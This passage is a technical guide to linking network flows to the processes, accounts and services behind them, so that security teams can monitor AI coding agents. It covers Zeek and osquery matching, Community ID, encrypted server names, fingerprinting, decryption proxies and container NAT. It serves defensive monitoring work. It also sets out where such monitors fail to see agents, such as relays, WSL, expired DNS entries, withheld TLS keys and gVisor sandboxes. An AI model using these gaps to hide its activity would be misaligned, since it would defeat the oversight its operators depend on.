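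Even a full five-tuple can recur. By default, Linux chooses the local port for an outgoing connection from about 28,000 ports, so a busy machine can reuse a port for the same destination within a day. Any search that covers more than a few minutes must therefore also match on time, even when the records are complete.

### The 2020 field test

Haas and colleagues ran zeek-osquery for three working days on the eleven office machines of a university computer science group. The machines used Linux distributions including Ubuntu, Fedora and Arch. A VPN carried their traffic to the campus, where a single Zeek instance monitored it and matched flows to host records in real time. The deployment monitored each machine for an average of 6 hours and 21 minutes a day.

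| | All flows | TCP | UDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flows seen | 344,366 | 273,241 | 70,929 |
| Share attributed to at least one process and user | 86.61% | 96.05% | 50.43% |

The other 196 flows were ICMP, which carries network control messages. Zeek alone identified the application for 212 flows, or 0.06%. It could identify applications only from unencrypted traffic, so the comparison mainly shows how little of this information was visible on the network.

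A flow counts as attributed if the system found at least one candidate for it. Of the attributed flows, 88.53% had exactly one candidate process, or about 77% of all flows. Attributed flows averaged 1.17 candidates, so those with more than one had about two and a half each. There was a single candidate user for 98.14% of attributed flows, but this was an easy test because only one person was logged in on each machine. Most of the remaining ambiguity probably involved system accounts, which could appear as candidates when the operating system and the user's program looked up names at the same time.

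UDP accounts for about three quarters of the flows with no process at all, chiefly because polling misses quick name lookups. For the others, Haas and colleagues give these causes:

- **Late host records.** Some short flows were over before their host records reached Zeek. A team that matches stored logs a few minutes later should recover many of these, so the TCP figure might have been higher without the real-time requirement.
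- **Two forms of one address.** Skype and some other applications wrote an IPv4 address inside an IPv6 address. The host record then contained the IPv6 form and the flow the IPv4 form. The remedy is to convert both to one form before comparing them. Without it, one application will have many socket records and hardly any matched flows.
- **Reused VPN addresses.** A machine sometimes left the VPN while a remote server was still sending to it, and another machine received its address. Zeek then looked for the socket on the new machine, which had never opened it.

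Name lookups also caused much of the ambiguity. Most programs on a machine send their lookups to the same server and port, so without a local port, each lookup can match several programs. When Haas and colleagues left out flows to the name servers, the share of flows matched to a unique process rose from 88.53% to 93.15%. Other vague matches, along with quickly reused pids and descriptors, can account for the remaining ambiguity.

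The way Unix starts programs creates a further ambiguity. To run curl, a shell normally copies itself, and the copy then calls `execve` to replace itself with curl, keeping the same pid. If a flow begins at about that moment, a record that gives only the pid and a rough time fits both the shell and curl. Haas and colleagues noticed this because programs that never use the network directly appeared as candidates for 0.18% of attributed flows. The true rate may be higher, since they would not have noticed cases where both programs use the network.

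Agents frequently start programs through a shell, so they should produce this ambiguity more often than office software does. It usually matters little, because the shell and curl share a pid and a parent. The process tree leads back to the agent either way, and only the program's name is in doubt. The user account is also the same, unless the new program runs with another user's permissions.

Haas and colleagues report event rates that are too low to use for estimating load. They give an average of 20.22 process events per minute from each machine, but their totals (2,793,406 process events from eleven machines, over three days of 381 minutes each) give about 222. The rates for socket and user events are also too low by a factor of eleven, so Haas and colleagues probably divided by the number of machines twice. The totals come to about 4.8 events a second from each machine, slightly more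 than the four a second in their load test.

### Coverage and correctness

All these percentages measure coverage. Haas and colleagues had no independent record of which process opened each flow, so they could not report how many matches were correct. Even when a flow has only one candidate process, that candidate can be wrong, for instance if the true process has no record and another process contacted the same address.

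Each attributed flow in their test matched only one host, but a lookup from address to host can return one answer every time and still often be wrong. sysdesign-wiki's *How Netflix Accurately Attributes eBPF Flow Logs* (2025) describes such a case at Netflix, whose system collected about 5 million TCP flow records a second. The system used messages about addresses being assigned and released to work out which workload (a running service) held each address, but some messages arrived late or out of order. Netflix compared the results for Zuul, its gateway service, with Zuul's routing configuration, which showed where Zuul's traffic should go. According to sysdesign-wiki, the system had misattributed about 40% of the dependencies it reported for Zuul.

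Netflix then had each host record its own workload's identity with each flow it captured, along with the flow's start and end times. In a two-week comparison after the change, engineers found no misattributed dependencies. The test covered workloads, not processes, and a dependency can include many flows, so neither figure is an error rate for the whole join. Still, a security team can have each host attach its own identifier to its socket records, so that the pairing depends less on a central list of addresses.

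Guessing which program opened an unmatched flow can remove whole applications from the data. MIRAGE, a dataset of phone traffic, assigns each unmatched flow to the program that opened most of the others, and marks which labels are guesses. Huang and Yang tested the effect of such guesses on 84,990 MIRAGE flows whose applications were known from host records, replacing each flow's label with the most common application among the other flows in the same capture. Only 4.54% of the labels changed, but 23 of the 47 applications disappeared from the labels.

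Those 23 applications had produced only 0.58% of the flows, so losing them would barely change an overall accuracy figure. A tool that an agent ran once on a developer's laptop could easily be lost in the same way. The guess would assign its flow to the browser, and overall accuracy would still be high. It is safer to leave an unmatched flow without a process.

The 2020 test also predates coding agents. Its most common applications were Firefox, with 23.17% of the flows, and Thunderbird, an email program, with 12.30%. A browser runs for hours, so its process record is easy to find. An agent's tools start and stop quickly, and they may run as several copies of one program contacting the same server. Both make this method less likely to find a unique process, so the 77% figure is a poor prediction for a machine that runs agents. A team might do much better than 77% with a source that records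 the local port, or worse with audit alone.

### From zeek-osquery to Zeek Agent

A team that wants to use zeek-osquery today should look at its successors. The original modified osquery's own code. In 2019 Corelight, a company founded by Zeek's creators, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to improve it. Trail of Bits' *Announcing the Zeek Agent* says technical limitations made the original unsuitable for production. The work ended in a complete rewrite called Zeek Agent, which could run alone or draw on osquery's tables. (This "agent" is a monitoring program with no language model.) Zeek's developers archived that version in February 2022.

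The current version, Zeek Agent v2, no longer connects to osquery, because that connection had added much of the complexity. Zeek's documentation describes it as experimental and warns that its tables may change without much notice. The project is still active, and Zeek's list of repositories shows an update on 30 April 2026.

Zeek Agent's socket event table has the columns this match needs: the time, the pid, the user ID, and both addresses and ports. On a Mac, it could fill the gap osquery leaves. The user has to grant permission to monitor network traffic during installation. The table isn't available on Windows, where Zeek Agent can only poll, so Sysmon remains the better source there. The separate process table includes each process's start time, which helps distinguish processes that used the same pid at different times.

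The 2020 percentages don't apply to Zeek Agent v2, which collects its data differently. Before relying on it, a team should run the same short-fetch test on it as on any other collector.

### Community ID

Many teams send all their logs to a central store and join them there. Tools may name and format the parts of the five-tuple differently, and *An update on Community ID* (Kreibich, 2019) calls the resulting join "tedious in the best case". Community ID replaces the five fields with one short string that different tools compute in the same way.

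The calculation in Corelight's *community-id-spec* (2018) first puts the endpoint with the numerically smaller address first, using the port to break a tie. It then applies a hash function, SHA-1, to the addresses, ports and protocol, along with a number called the seed, which is normally 0. The result, in text form with a version number in front, is the ID. For a TCP connection between 10.0.0.1 port 1234 and 192.168.0.1 port 80, it is:

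```text
1:K4ienR4L7rjxkkNvuZGIZwbbphY=
```

The laptop's record and the build server's record of one SSH connection get the same ID because the calculation sorts the endpoints, so nobody has to swap the source and destination to match them. osquery has supported the standard since version 4.2.0, and Zeek has a built-in function for it. Security Onion's *Community ID* describes a monitoring platform that enables the standard in both Zeek and Suricata, another network monitor. The platform can also compute an ID for logs that arrive without one.

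A Community ID contains no information beyond the five-tuple. A Linux audit record without a local port can't yield a usable ID, so Community IDs wouldn't help separate the three audit records in the worked example. The ID also doesn't include a time, so two connections with the same five-tuple get the same one. Corelight expects users to tell them apart by their timing.

Two offices that use the same private addresses can produce the same ID for unrelated connections, though giving each office its own seed would prevent this. If a device between the laptop and the sensor rewrites the addresses, the two records of one connection will get different IDs. The specification still describes version 1, the only version so far, as a prototype.

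### Making the link inside the kernel

These matching problems all arise because the host and the sensor make separate records that someone has to pair later. Fink (2006), in *Visual Correlation of Network Traffic and Host Processes for Computer Security*, traced the difficulty to the layered design of network software. The layer that routes packets and the layer that tracks which process owns a socket do not share the information needed for matching. Fink modified the kernel to connect the two layers.

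eBPF now makes this possible without a modified kernel. Powelson, Kuzniar and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Pivot Attack Detection via System and Network Information*, built a Linux system called Stitch to detect attackers who relay traffic through a compromised machine. When a packet arrives, Stitch uses the flow's five-tuple as a label and attaches it to the receiving socket. The process that accepts the connection gets the label, and so do any children it starts. If one of these processes opens an outgoing connection, Stitch copies the label to the new socket and its flow.

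Stitch therefore links a flow to a process while the socket exists, and it doesn't need to compare two clocks or guess a missing port. It can still lose links because it keeps its labels in fixed-size tables and discards the least recently used entry when a table is full. Another limit is that a child process keeps its parent's label even if its own connection has nothing to do with the original flow.

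Powelson and colleagues tested Stitch for more than 80 days on two university servers, where its false-positive rate for relay attacks never exceeded 0.006%. Stitch raised an alert only when a labelled outgoing flow closely matched an incoming flow in size and timing. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the labels alone were right, and the researchers did not measure how many flows Stitch linked to the correct process.

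## Naming the remote service when the traffic is encrypted

Encryption does not interfere with matching a flow to a process. Routers need addresses and ports to deliver packets, so TLS leaves the five-tuple readable. Haas and colleagues didn't use connection contents to match connections to processes, so they would have matched the same 96% of TCP connections if all of them had been encrypted.

Encryption hides what the process requested, and it can hide which service the process reached. On the laptop, the team knows that curl connected to port 443 at 13.32.202.2. Many sites share that CloudFront address, so the team still has to find out which one curl contacted. The team faces the same problem with the agent's own process. A Python script connected to a shared address could be an agent calling a model or a backup job uploading files, and the name of the service may be the only way to tell.

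### Server names and shared addresses

When many sites share an IP address, the server needs to know which one the client wants before it can choose a certificate. The client therefore puts the site's name in the `server_name` field of its opening message, the ClientHello, and Zeek copies the name into its TLS log. Some clients omit the field. In *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases*, Blake Anderson and David McGrew of Cisco found the field in about 90% of connections at one corporate site.

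Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), the 2026 standard by Rescorla and colleagues, hides the server name. The client writes two versions of its opening message. The inner version contains the real name, and the client encrypts it with a public key that it usually gets from DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. The outer version stays readable and contains a general name for the provider. Anderson and McGrew expected an earlier draft of ECH to make all connections to one provider show the same server name. In Zeek's log, the general name is easier to misread than an empty field because the entry looks complete.

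When ECH hides the service's name on the network, the name may still be recorded on the laptop. If the program used the system's resolver, Sysmon's event 22 or the DNS cache may contain the name. For curl, the command line usually contains the whole web address, which is more than Zeek could read even without ECH. A program that sends its own encrypted lookups and reads its web addresses from a configuration file leaves the name in none of these places.

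The remote address alone can sometimes identify the service. Anthropic publishes address ranges dedicated to its API, so a flow to one of them is going to that API, whatever the client put in `server_name`. The other four model services that Canale and Soulis tested (OpenAI, Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq) used shared content-delivery networks, so the address is weak evidence of which service the client contacted.

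Even a correct name may not show which company's model answered. OpenRouter, for example, is an aggregator that resells models from many companies through one API. A relay offers a provider's API under an unrelated domain, and most agents can switch to a relay through a single environment variable, such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL`.

### How Agent Detector identifies a model service

Agent Detector runs on the endpoint and doesn't use a network sensor. Windows' TCP table gives it the process and remote address of each connection, but not the name of the service. To find the name, it uses a catalog of 184 host names, name patterns and address ranges for AI services. A scan works roughly like this:

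1. It looks up each exact host name from the catalog in Windows' DNS cache, without sending a query, and notes the addresses it finds.
2. It compares each connection's remote address with those addresses and with the dedicated ranges.
3. If one matches, it labels the process as connected to that service. It skips browsers, on the grounds that a web proxy already covers them.
4. It checks whether the labelled process has a shell or interpreter among its children or grandchildren.

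Agent Detector reports a connection to a dedicated range with medium confidence. If only the DNS cache identifies the connection, the finding has low confidence, which is below the alert threshold. If the process also has a shell beneath it, Agent Detector reports a "probable agent" with medium confidence. It also looks for installed AI tools, their configuration files, and variables such as `OPENAI_BASE_URL`.

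The low rating for shared addresses makes sense because the DNS cache covers the whole machine. If the agent looks up a model provider and curl then connects to an unrelated site at the same address, Agent Detector will label curl as connected to the model provider. This didn't happen with any of the ordinary programs in the tests, but few of them used the same delivery networks.

Reading the cache was harder than Canale and Soulis expected. Python, Node.js and .NET store their lookups under an unusual combination of record type and options, which early versions of Agent Detector didn't search for. One of these versions missed every agent whose provider used a shared network. Canale and Soulis first blamed missing administrator rights, but running the scan as an administrator didn't help. The Windows function that should list all cached names also returned nothing on their machine, so Agent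 Detector could look up only names it already knew in full. This excludes services such as Azure OpenAI, which give each customer a separate subdomain. A team that relies on the cache should first test it with a connection whose destination is known.

### When the name expires

A DNS cache drops each answer when its time limit expires. An agent that keeps its connection open doesn't need to look up the name again, so the connection can outlast the only local record of the remote service's name.

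Canale and Soulis measured this with one synthetic agent for each of the four services on shared networks. In each of three runs, every agent held a connection open for the full six minutes while Agent Detector scanned every 15 seconds. Of the 288 scans, 168 (58%) identified the service, and none did so after 295 seconds. For Mistral, OpenRouter and Groq, identification stopped after two to five minutes. OpenAI's answers last at most 60 seconds, and its connection was identifiable for 55 seconds in one run, ten seconds in another and not at all in the third.

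If an agent opens a connection at a random time, looks up the name once and stays connected for an hour, the chance that Agent Detector's hourly scan runs within 300 seconds after the lookup is 300/3600, or about 8%. For an answer that lasts 60 seconds, the chance is under 2%. It is higher if another program on the machine keeps looking up the same name.

A poll can therefore easily match a long connection to a process, but the connection's name will probably have expired from the cache. Short connections are easy to miss, though the name is probably still cached when a poll does catch one. In a second phase of the test, the agents closed each connection two seconds after a call and had to look up the name again for the next one. Of the 31 scans that found an agent connected, 25 identified the service.

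The remedy is to save the name when the connection opens. Zeek already does this if the name is readable, and its log entry doesn't expire. On the host, Sysmon's event 22 similarly records DNS lookups. Canale and Soulis suggest that an endpoint detector could keep its own history of lookups, but the detector would then have to run continuously.

### Behavioural twins

If the service has no usable name, an investigator might try to recognise an agent by what it does. An agent typically holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that this pattern isn't enough to identify an agent, because ordinary automation can do the same.

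They describe what a detector can observe about a running program *p* as a pair:

*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*))

Here *β* is a program's behaviour, such as the shape of its process tree and the number, timing and volume of its connections. *ι* is its identity, meaning any text that names a product or service, including host names and address ranges. Generic program names such as `python.exe` count as behaviour because they don't identify a product. Two programs *a* and *b* are *behavioural twins* if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). Any detector *f* that uses only *β* must then give *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), so if *a* is an agent and *b* is not, it will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about its twin.

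Canale and Soulis rightly call the statement trivial, since it follows directly from the definition. How much it matters depends on how often real programs are twins. It's easy to construct a twin by pointing an agent's script at a package index instead of a model. Real agents and automation may still differ in ways that a better detector could measure. For example, a model's reply arrives in a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command just after a reply ends. These features are part of *β*, so the argument doesn't rule out a detector that uses them.

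### What the bench showed

Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 benign workloads. Most of the agents kept a connection open to a real AI service, called it every five seconds with an invalid key, and sent harmless commands to a shell. Three of the benign workloads ran the same scripts against the Python package index, the npm package registry and Microsoft Graph instead of an AI service. The other six included ordinary developer tasks such as `npm install`.

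They compared Agent Detector with two rules based only on behaviour. The narrower rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, that had a connection to port 443 and a shell among its children or grandchildren. The broader rule dropped the interpreter requirement. These are the majority results from five runs as an ordinary user:

| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Twins flagged, of 3 | Other benign workloads flagged, of 6 |
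|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower rule | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Broader rule | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The other benign workload that both rules flagged was `npm install`, which downloads packages over TLS and runs their install scripts in a shell. Both rules missed an agent that used a model on the same machine and an agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

Canale and Soulis say these figures are the most favorable to Agent Detector in their paper, for three reasons. Two of the twelve agents were detected in only three of the five runs. They had already used some of the test cases to find and correct errors in earlier versions of the program. Every scan ran within seconds of an agent starting, while the agent's name was still in the cache. They add that the confidence intervals overlap and that precision (the share of flagged programs that really are agents) depends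 on how many twins the bench contains. Without the three twins, the narrower rule's precision would rise from 69% to 90%.

The scoring is also generous, because two of the twelve agents counted as detected only because they connected to Anthropic's API, and a simple client with no tools produced the same finding. If only "probable agent" findings count, Agent Detector caught 10 of the 12, the same number as the broader rule but without the false alarms. That is still good evidence that the service's name separates agents from their twins.

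Agent Detector fails when it can't name the service. In a separate test, an agent used a relay whose address was written into its code and missing from the catalog. Agent Detector missed it in every run, while both behavioural rules flagged it. None of the detectors caught an agent running inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, a virtual machine for Linux programs.

### Identifying the program from its TLS fingerprint

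A network sensor can also look for clues in the encrypted connection itself, such as the TLS fingerprint, which is the list of options in a client's opening message. The fingerprint reveals more about the software library that wrote the message than about the program using that library. Among the 100 most common fingerprints in Anderson and McGrew's data from May 2020, the median number of differently named programs per fingerprint was 24.5.

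*Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* narrows these down by also using the destination. To build its training data, Anderson and McGrew joined host and network records by five-tuple and start time. If several records shared a five-tuple, they paired those closest in time. They discarded pairs more than five seconds apart, which removed less than 0.1% of the data.

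For a new connection, the system considers the programs it has already seen with that fingerprint and picks the program *z* with the highest score:

log P(*z*) + Σ *w*ᵢ log P(*f*ᵢ | *z*)

The first term reflects how common the program is. The sum covers destination features *f*ᵢ, such as the server name, the address and the network that owns the address, each with a weight *w*ᵢ for how informative it is. A rare program can therefore score highest if it's the one that usually contacts that destination.

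This system's F₁ score of more than 0.99 is for identifying families of programs, such as all of Microsoft Office or all browsers based on Chromium. For individual programs, it scored 0.965. For families, it scored 0.895 using only the fingerprint and 0.856 using only the server name. It still scored 0.981 using everything except the server name, so ECH might not hurt such a system much as long as addresses remain informative.

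The system needs recent training data. Anderson and McGrew tested it on about 279 million connections from June 2020. Only 8,781 of them had an unfamiliar fingerprint when the training data came from the month before, compared with 33 million when it came from July 2019. A team would therefore have to keep collecting host records from at least some machines to identify programs on the others.

The results may not carry over well to agents. Only about 0.01% of the data came from Linux. The system also tended to mistake applications built on Chromium, such as Slack, for browsers, and Cursor and similar AI code editors are built on Chromium too. It identified 99% of connections from `kubectl`, a tool for managing server clusters, but only 68% of those from `terraform`, which sets up cloud resources. It could probably identify a home-made agent only as "Python" at best. It doesn't report a process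 ID or an account.

### Recognising agents by the shape of their traffic

Packet sizes and timing also remain visible. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, a classifier that uses only these. It divides the traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and feeds the counts to a neural network. A web search tends to produce one burst when the results arrive and another when the model summarises them, while image generation produces some text, a wait and then a large transfer.

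AgentPrint distinguished 50 agents with an F₁ score of 0.866 and recognised five kinds of activity with a score of 0.924. When the test included agents not in the training data, the median score for the 50 was still above 0.80. AgentPrint used prompts designed to trigger each agent's main function, because an email-writing agent that gets a casual health question produces much the same traffic as any chatbot. Everyday use would include many such unrelated questions, so accuracy would probably be lower.

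AgentPrint analyses the traffic between a user and an agent service that runs the tools itself. The team's coding agent runs its tools on the laptop, where curl's connection to CloudFront is a separate flow. Traffic shape might help the team recognise the agent's connection to its model provider, but it wouldn't show that the agent ran curl. Even with a perfect classifier, the team would have to join its output to host records to show which program was running and under which account.

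The method can also reveal a lot about people. Zhang and colleagues guessed a person's type of job, out of 12 categories, from the mix of agents that person had used. For 69.1% of 49 real participants, the right category was among the top three guesses, compared with about 25% for three random guesses. A company that installed such a classifier to find agents would also collect evidence about what its staff do all day. A service could make the method less accurate by adding dummy packets or sending data in batches, but this would reduce speed somewhat and use some extra bandwidth.

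### Decrypting traffic at a proxy

To learn which page curl requested, the team has to read the decrypted request. An inspecting proxy sits between the program and the server, presents its own certificate to the program, decrypts the request, and forwards it to the server over a second TLS connection. The program accepts the proxy's certificate only if it trusts the authority that issued it.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldNet*, ran such a proxy on the agent's machine, alongside an ordinary packet capture. The proxy recovers each request's method, host and path, and the reply's status. Some programs, including Claude Desktop, can bypass it by using QUIC, a transport protocol that runs over UDP. Yuan and colleagues therefore blocked UDP traffic to port 443, which makes these programs fall back to connections the proxy can handle.

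ShieldNet is designed to find MCP tools that contain hidden malicious code, and its F₁ score on individual traces was 0.995. Each trace covered one tool call, and the researchers filtered out unrelated traffic. The score therefore measures how well ShieldNet can judge traffic already known to come from a particular tool, not how well a request can be traced to one of several running tools.

A proxy creates security risks too. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (Wilkens, Haas and colleagues, 2021) points out that the client can no longer check the real server's certificate and must rely on the proxy to do so. An attacker who obtains the proxy's signing key and a position on the network can read and change everyone's traffic. The proxy also makes traffic harder to attribute to a process, because the outgoing internet connection now belongs to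 the proxy.

Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates will reject the proxy's certificate. The failure is easy to notice because the agent's tool will stop working and report a certificate error. Exempting the tool from the proxy fixes it but leaves its requests unreadable.

### Sending session keys to the sensor

Wilkens and colleagues propose having the host send its TLS session keys to Zeek, which can use them to decrypt its copy of the traffic. The program still connects directly to the server, so it checks the real certificate and the five-tuple doesn't change. This is a big advantage over a proxy for a team that already matches flows to processes.

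The simplest way to get the keys is a logging feature in common TLS libraries such as OpenSSL. If an environment variable is set, the library writes each connection's secret to a file, along with a random number that the client sends unencrypted in its first message. Zeek uses this number to match the secret to the connection. Tools that an agent starts normally inherit its environment variables, so one setting could cover many of them, but a program whose library ignores the variable won't log any keys. On Linux, some programs pass their keys to the kernel so that it can handle the encryption, and a privileged monitor can copy the keys at that point. Haas and colleagues built a proof of concept of this kernel method for zeek-osquery.

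The keys have to reach Zeek before it processes the packets. Wilkens and colleagues found that delaying the traffic by 40 milliseconds was enough to decrypt 99.99% of the connections in their test. With decryption, Zeek took about 2.5 times as long as it did to process the same traffic unencrypted. The increase would be larger for a sensor that currently skips encrypted contents, because it would also have to analyse them.

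Wilkens and colleagues' prototype is far from ready to deploy. It supports one encryption method, used with TLS 1.2, and can't handle resumed sessions, in which a client reuses secrets from an earlier connection. They tested it with Firefox visiting 1,000 popular websites, not with the mix of programs an agent runs.

The host can choose which keys to send, so a company could leave its staff's connections to banking or medical sites encrypted, but the prototype has no way to match each key to a site. Malware on the host could also hide by withholding its own keys. In Zeek's log, a withheld key, a late key and an unsupported program can all appear as an encrypted connection with no request inside. The keys need careful protection because, with the encryption methods that modern TLS uses, a sensor that can decrypt a connection could also forge packets on it.

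### Many requests on one connection

The team may match a flow to the right process and service and still not know which request it is looking at. Setting up a TLS connection takes time, so programs often keep one open and reuse it. HTTP/2, a widely used version of the web's protocol, also lets a client send several requests at once on the same connection. It labels the parts of each request with a stream number, but TLS encrypts those numbers.

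This hardly matters for curl on the laptop, because each curl process normally fetches one page over its own connection and then exits. But an agent that fetches pages inside its own process can send several requests over one connection. Suppose it connects to a documentation site at 10:00 and requests two pages at once, one for the main task and one for a sub-agent. At 10:14, the developer asks about something else, and the agent fetches a third page over the same connection. Zeek logs one flow, with one total for bytes sent and one for bytes received. The team can attribute the flow to the agent's process but can't tell which page was large, or whether a particular page was among the three.

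The server name can also be wrong for some requests. HTTP/2 lets a client reuse a connection for a second site if both sites share the address and the certificate covers both. The opening message names only the first site, so an investigator searching Zeek's log for visits to the second would find no flow with its name, although the machine may have a DNS record for it.

Decryption separates the requests, but only if it works from the start of the connection. HTTP/2 compresses each request's headers by referring to earlier ones, so missing the first packets can make later requests unreadable. Wilkens and colleagues note that Zeek usually can't parse the HTTP/2 data fully if the key arrives late.

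Matching a decrypted request to particular packets can also be hard, because one request may span several packets and one packet may contain parts of several requests. Yuan and colleagues first considered replacing packet records with the decrypted requests closest in time, but this could remove or misplace packets that belonged to something else. Instead, they kept both the packet records and the requests and sorted them by time.

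A decrypted request still doesn't identify the tool call behind it. If two calls in the same process fetch the same page at the same moment, their requests may be identical. The agent's own log may help, and so may a probe that reads the text inside the process before it is encrypted.

A team that controls how its agents run can avoid much of this ambiguity by turning off connection reuse in the tools that fetch pages. Each request then gets its own flow, with its own five-tuple and byte counts, and usually a new name lookup if the last one has expired. However, opening a new TLS connection for every request slows each fetch and creates more short-lived sockets for the collectors to catch.

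## Following traffic out of sandboxes, virtual machines and proxies

So far, curl has run directly on the laptop, and its socket had the same address and port that Zeek logged. Agents often run their tools in a *sandbox* instead, a restricted environment such as a container or a virtual machine. A sandbox can have its own addresses and process numbers, or it can reach the network only through another program. By the time the flow reaches the sensor, its source address and port may have changed, and its socket may belong to a different process. The usual join then returns nothing or a process that only relayed the traffic.

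The table gives the common arrangements, with curl as the tool:

| Where the request comes from | Process that appears to own the flow | Process that caused it | Record that restores the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A container with address translation | None | curl, under a different pid on the host | The host's translation table and the container's identifier |
| A sandbox with a user-space network stack | The stack's helper program, or none | curl in the sandbox | Socket or system call records from inside the sandbox |
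| A virtual machine | The virtualisation program, or none | curl in the guest system | A sensor in the guest |
| A sandbox behind a local proxy | The proxy | curl in the sandbox | The proxy's log |
| The provider's servers | The agent, connected to its provider | A program at the provider | The provider's log |

### A container with its own network

Linux can give a group of processes a *network namespace*, with its own interfaces, addresses and ports. Docker, a widely used container program, normally gives each container a namespace and a private address such as 172.17.0.2. Machines elsewhere on the network can't reply to that address, so the host replaces it with its own in every outgoing packet, a process called *network address translation* (NAT). The host keeps a table of its translations so it can pass each reply to the right container.

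Suppose the laptop runs Linux and the whole agent runs in a Docker container. A tool call starts curl, which fetches the page from CloudFront. When Linux forwards the container's traffic, it usually changes the source address but keeps the source port. Here, another container is already using the same port for the same server, so the host picks a new port.

| | Inside the container | On the host | At the sensor |
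|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | 172.17.0.2 | 172.17.0.2, translated to 192.168.4.142 | 192.168.4.142 |
| Source port | 41830 | 41830, translated to 52011 | 52011 |
| Destination | 13.32.202.2, port 443 | The same | The same |
| curl's process ID | 27 | 48120 | Not visible |

The pid differs because containers normally number their own processes, starting from 1. If the agent's log shows that it started process 27, searching the host's records for pid 27 will find an unrelated system process. While curl is running, Linux lists both pids on the `NSpid` line of `/proc/48120/status`.

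Starting from Zeek's log, the team can trace the flow in four steps:

1. It searches the laptop's socket records for 192.168.4.142, port 52011, and finds nothing.
2. It searches the translation table for the same address and port, and finds the entry below.
3. It searches the socket records again, this time for 172.17.0.2, port 41830, and finds pid 48120.
4. It looks up pid 48120 in the process records, which give curl's command line and, above it, the shell and the agent.

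```text
tcp  ESTABLISHED
     src=172.17.0.2   dst=13.32.202.2    sport=41830  dport=443
     src=13.32.202.2  dst=192.168.4.142  sport=443    dport=52011
```

The first line of addresses describes curl's packets before translation, and the second describes the replies that the host expects.

The translation table is much easier to poll than the socket table. By default, Linux keeps the entry for a TCP connection for about two minutes after a normal close, so polling every minute will catch even a fetch that took 0.13 seconds. If either end resets the connection, however, the entry lasts only about ten seconds. An entry doesn't include the process, but its private address identifies the container, so the team can attribute the flow to a container even when it has no record of curl's socket.

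The private address alone doesn't identify a container, because Docker may give 172.17.0.2 to a new container as soon as the old one stops, and every other Docker host may use the same address. The team also has to match on the host and the time, and preferably on the container's identifier. Linux keeps that identifier in the name of the process's *control group*, which the kernel uses to limit the memory and processor time of a set of processes. The collector should copy the identifier when the process starts, since it is hard to recover afterwards.

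Address translation can also make a more detailed socket record match worse than a less detailed one. A kernel probe correctly records curl's local address and port as 172.17.0.2 and 41830, but a strict comparison with Zeek's flow rejects the record because the flow has the translated address. A Linux audit record has no local address to compare, so it still matches on the destination, but so do records from any other process that contacted the same server. A team that switches from audit to kernel probes may therefore lose matches for its container traffic until it adds the translation step.

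If the sensor is outside the office router, the router has probably translated the address again, so the team needs the router's translation table too. The team could also run a second sensor on the laptop's internal container network, where packets still have their original addresses.

### From the container to the agent

In the example, the agent and curl share a container, so the process tree connects them. Zheng and colleagues used this arrangement, running each task in its own container and each tool call as a subprocess inside it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish example development containers that also hold the whole agent.

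An agent can also run on the host and start a container with a `docker` command. Docker's background service then creates the container, so the ancestors of a curl process inside it lead to that service and not to the agent. The agent's process tree contains only the short-lived `docker` command. To link the traffic to the agent, the team has to match that command to the container it started, using Docker's event log or the container's name and start time.

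A container identifier is most useful when only one task uses the container. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs for agents that serve many users. Coding agents commonly give each request its own terminal container, so that one user's files and processes don't interfere with another's. Agents that search the web or answer questions from a document collection send the tool calls from all concurrent requests to one shared container.

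In Choi and colleagues' setup, the search container offers one tool for searching the web and another for fetching and summarising pages. Every page fetched for any user comes from this container, and possibly from the same process in it. They tested rates of 0.5 to 6 requests a second. If each request took 20 seconds (an assumed figure), 10 to 120 would be in progress at once, all with the same container identifier. The component that coordinates the requests can match each tool call to its request, but an investigator can do so only if the tool container receives and logs a request identifier.

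The coordinating component also runs in its own container and makes the calls to the model. Agent Detector looks for a shell beneath a process that calls a model, which wouldn't work here even on one Linux machine because the shell and the calling process are in different process trees.

Creating a new container for every tool call would give a finer identifier, but it would be slow. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, container images averaged 3.5 GB, and starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the time for a whole task. Their system, AgentCgroup, creates control groups that follow tool-call boundaries inside one container. These groups are meant to limit memory and processor use. A kernel probe that recorded the control group with each new socket could also link the socket to a tool call, though Zheng and colleagues did not try this.

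### A network stack in user space

Setting up NAT on the host requires administrator rights. When Podman, the container program in Zheng and colleagues' tests, runs without them, a helper program (`pasta`, or `slirp4netns` in older versions) carries the container's traffic. The helper receives curl's packets and opens a second, ordinary connection from the host to the same server.

The host then has two socket records for one fetch. The helper's record has the five-tuple that Zeek logged, so the usual join returns only `pasta`. curl's record has the same destination but a different local port. The kernel's translation table has no entry linking the two, because the helper keeps the link in its own memory.

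The team can still identify the container from the helper, because Podman normally starts a separate helper for each container. Inside the container, the team can look for a socket with the same remote address and port that opened at about the same time. If two copies of curl contacted CloudFront at once, both are candidates, as they are when audit leaves out the local port. `pasta` normally gives the container the same address as the host, so curl's record may have the right source address but the wrong port, which looks like a logging error.

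gVisor, Google's sandbox for containers, hides more from the host. It runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary process, and that process handles curl's system calls and, by default, builds the TCP packets itself. The host's kernel forwards the packets but has no TCP socket for the connection. Audit records no `connect` call from curl, and a probe in the host's TCP code doesn't fire. GKE Sandbox, a Google Cloud service that Choi and colleagues mention as a way to isolate tools, uses gVisor.

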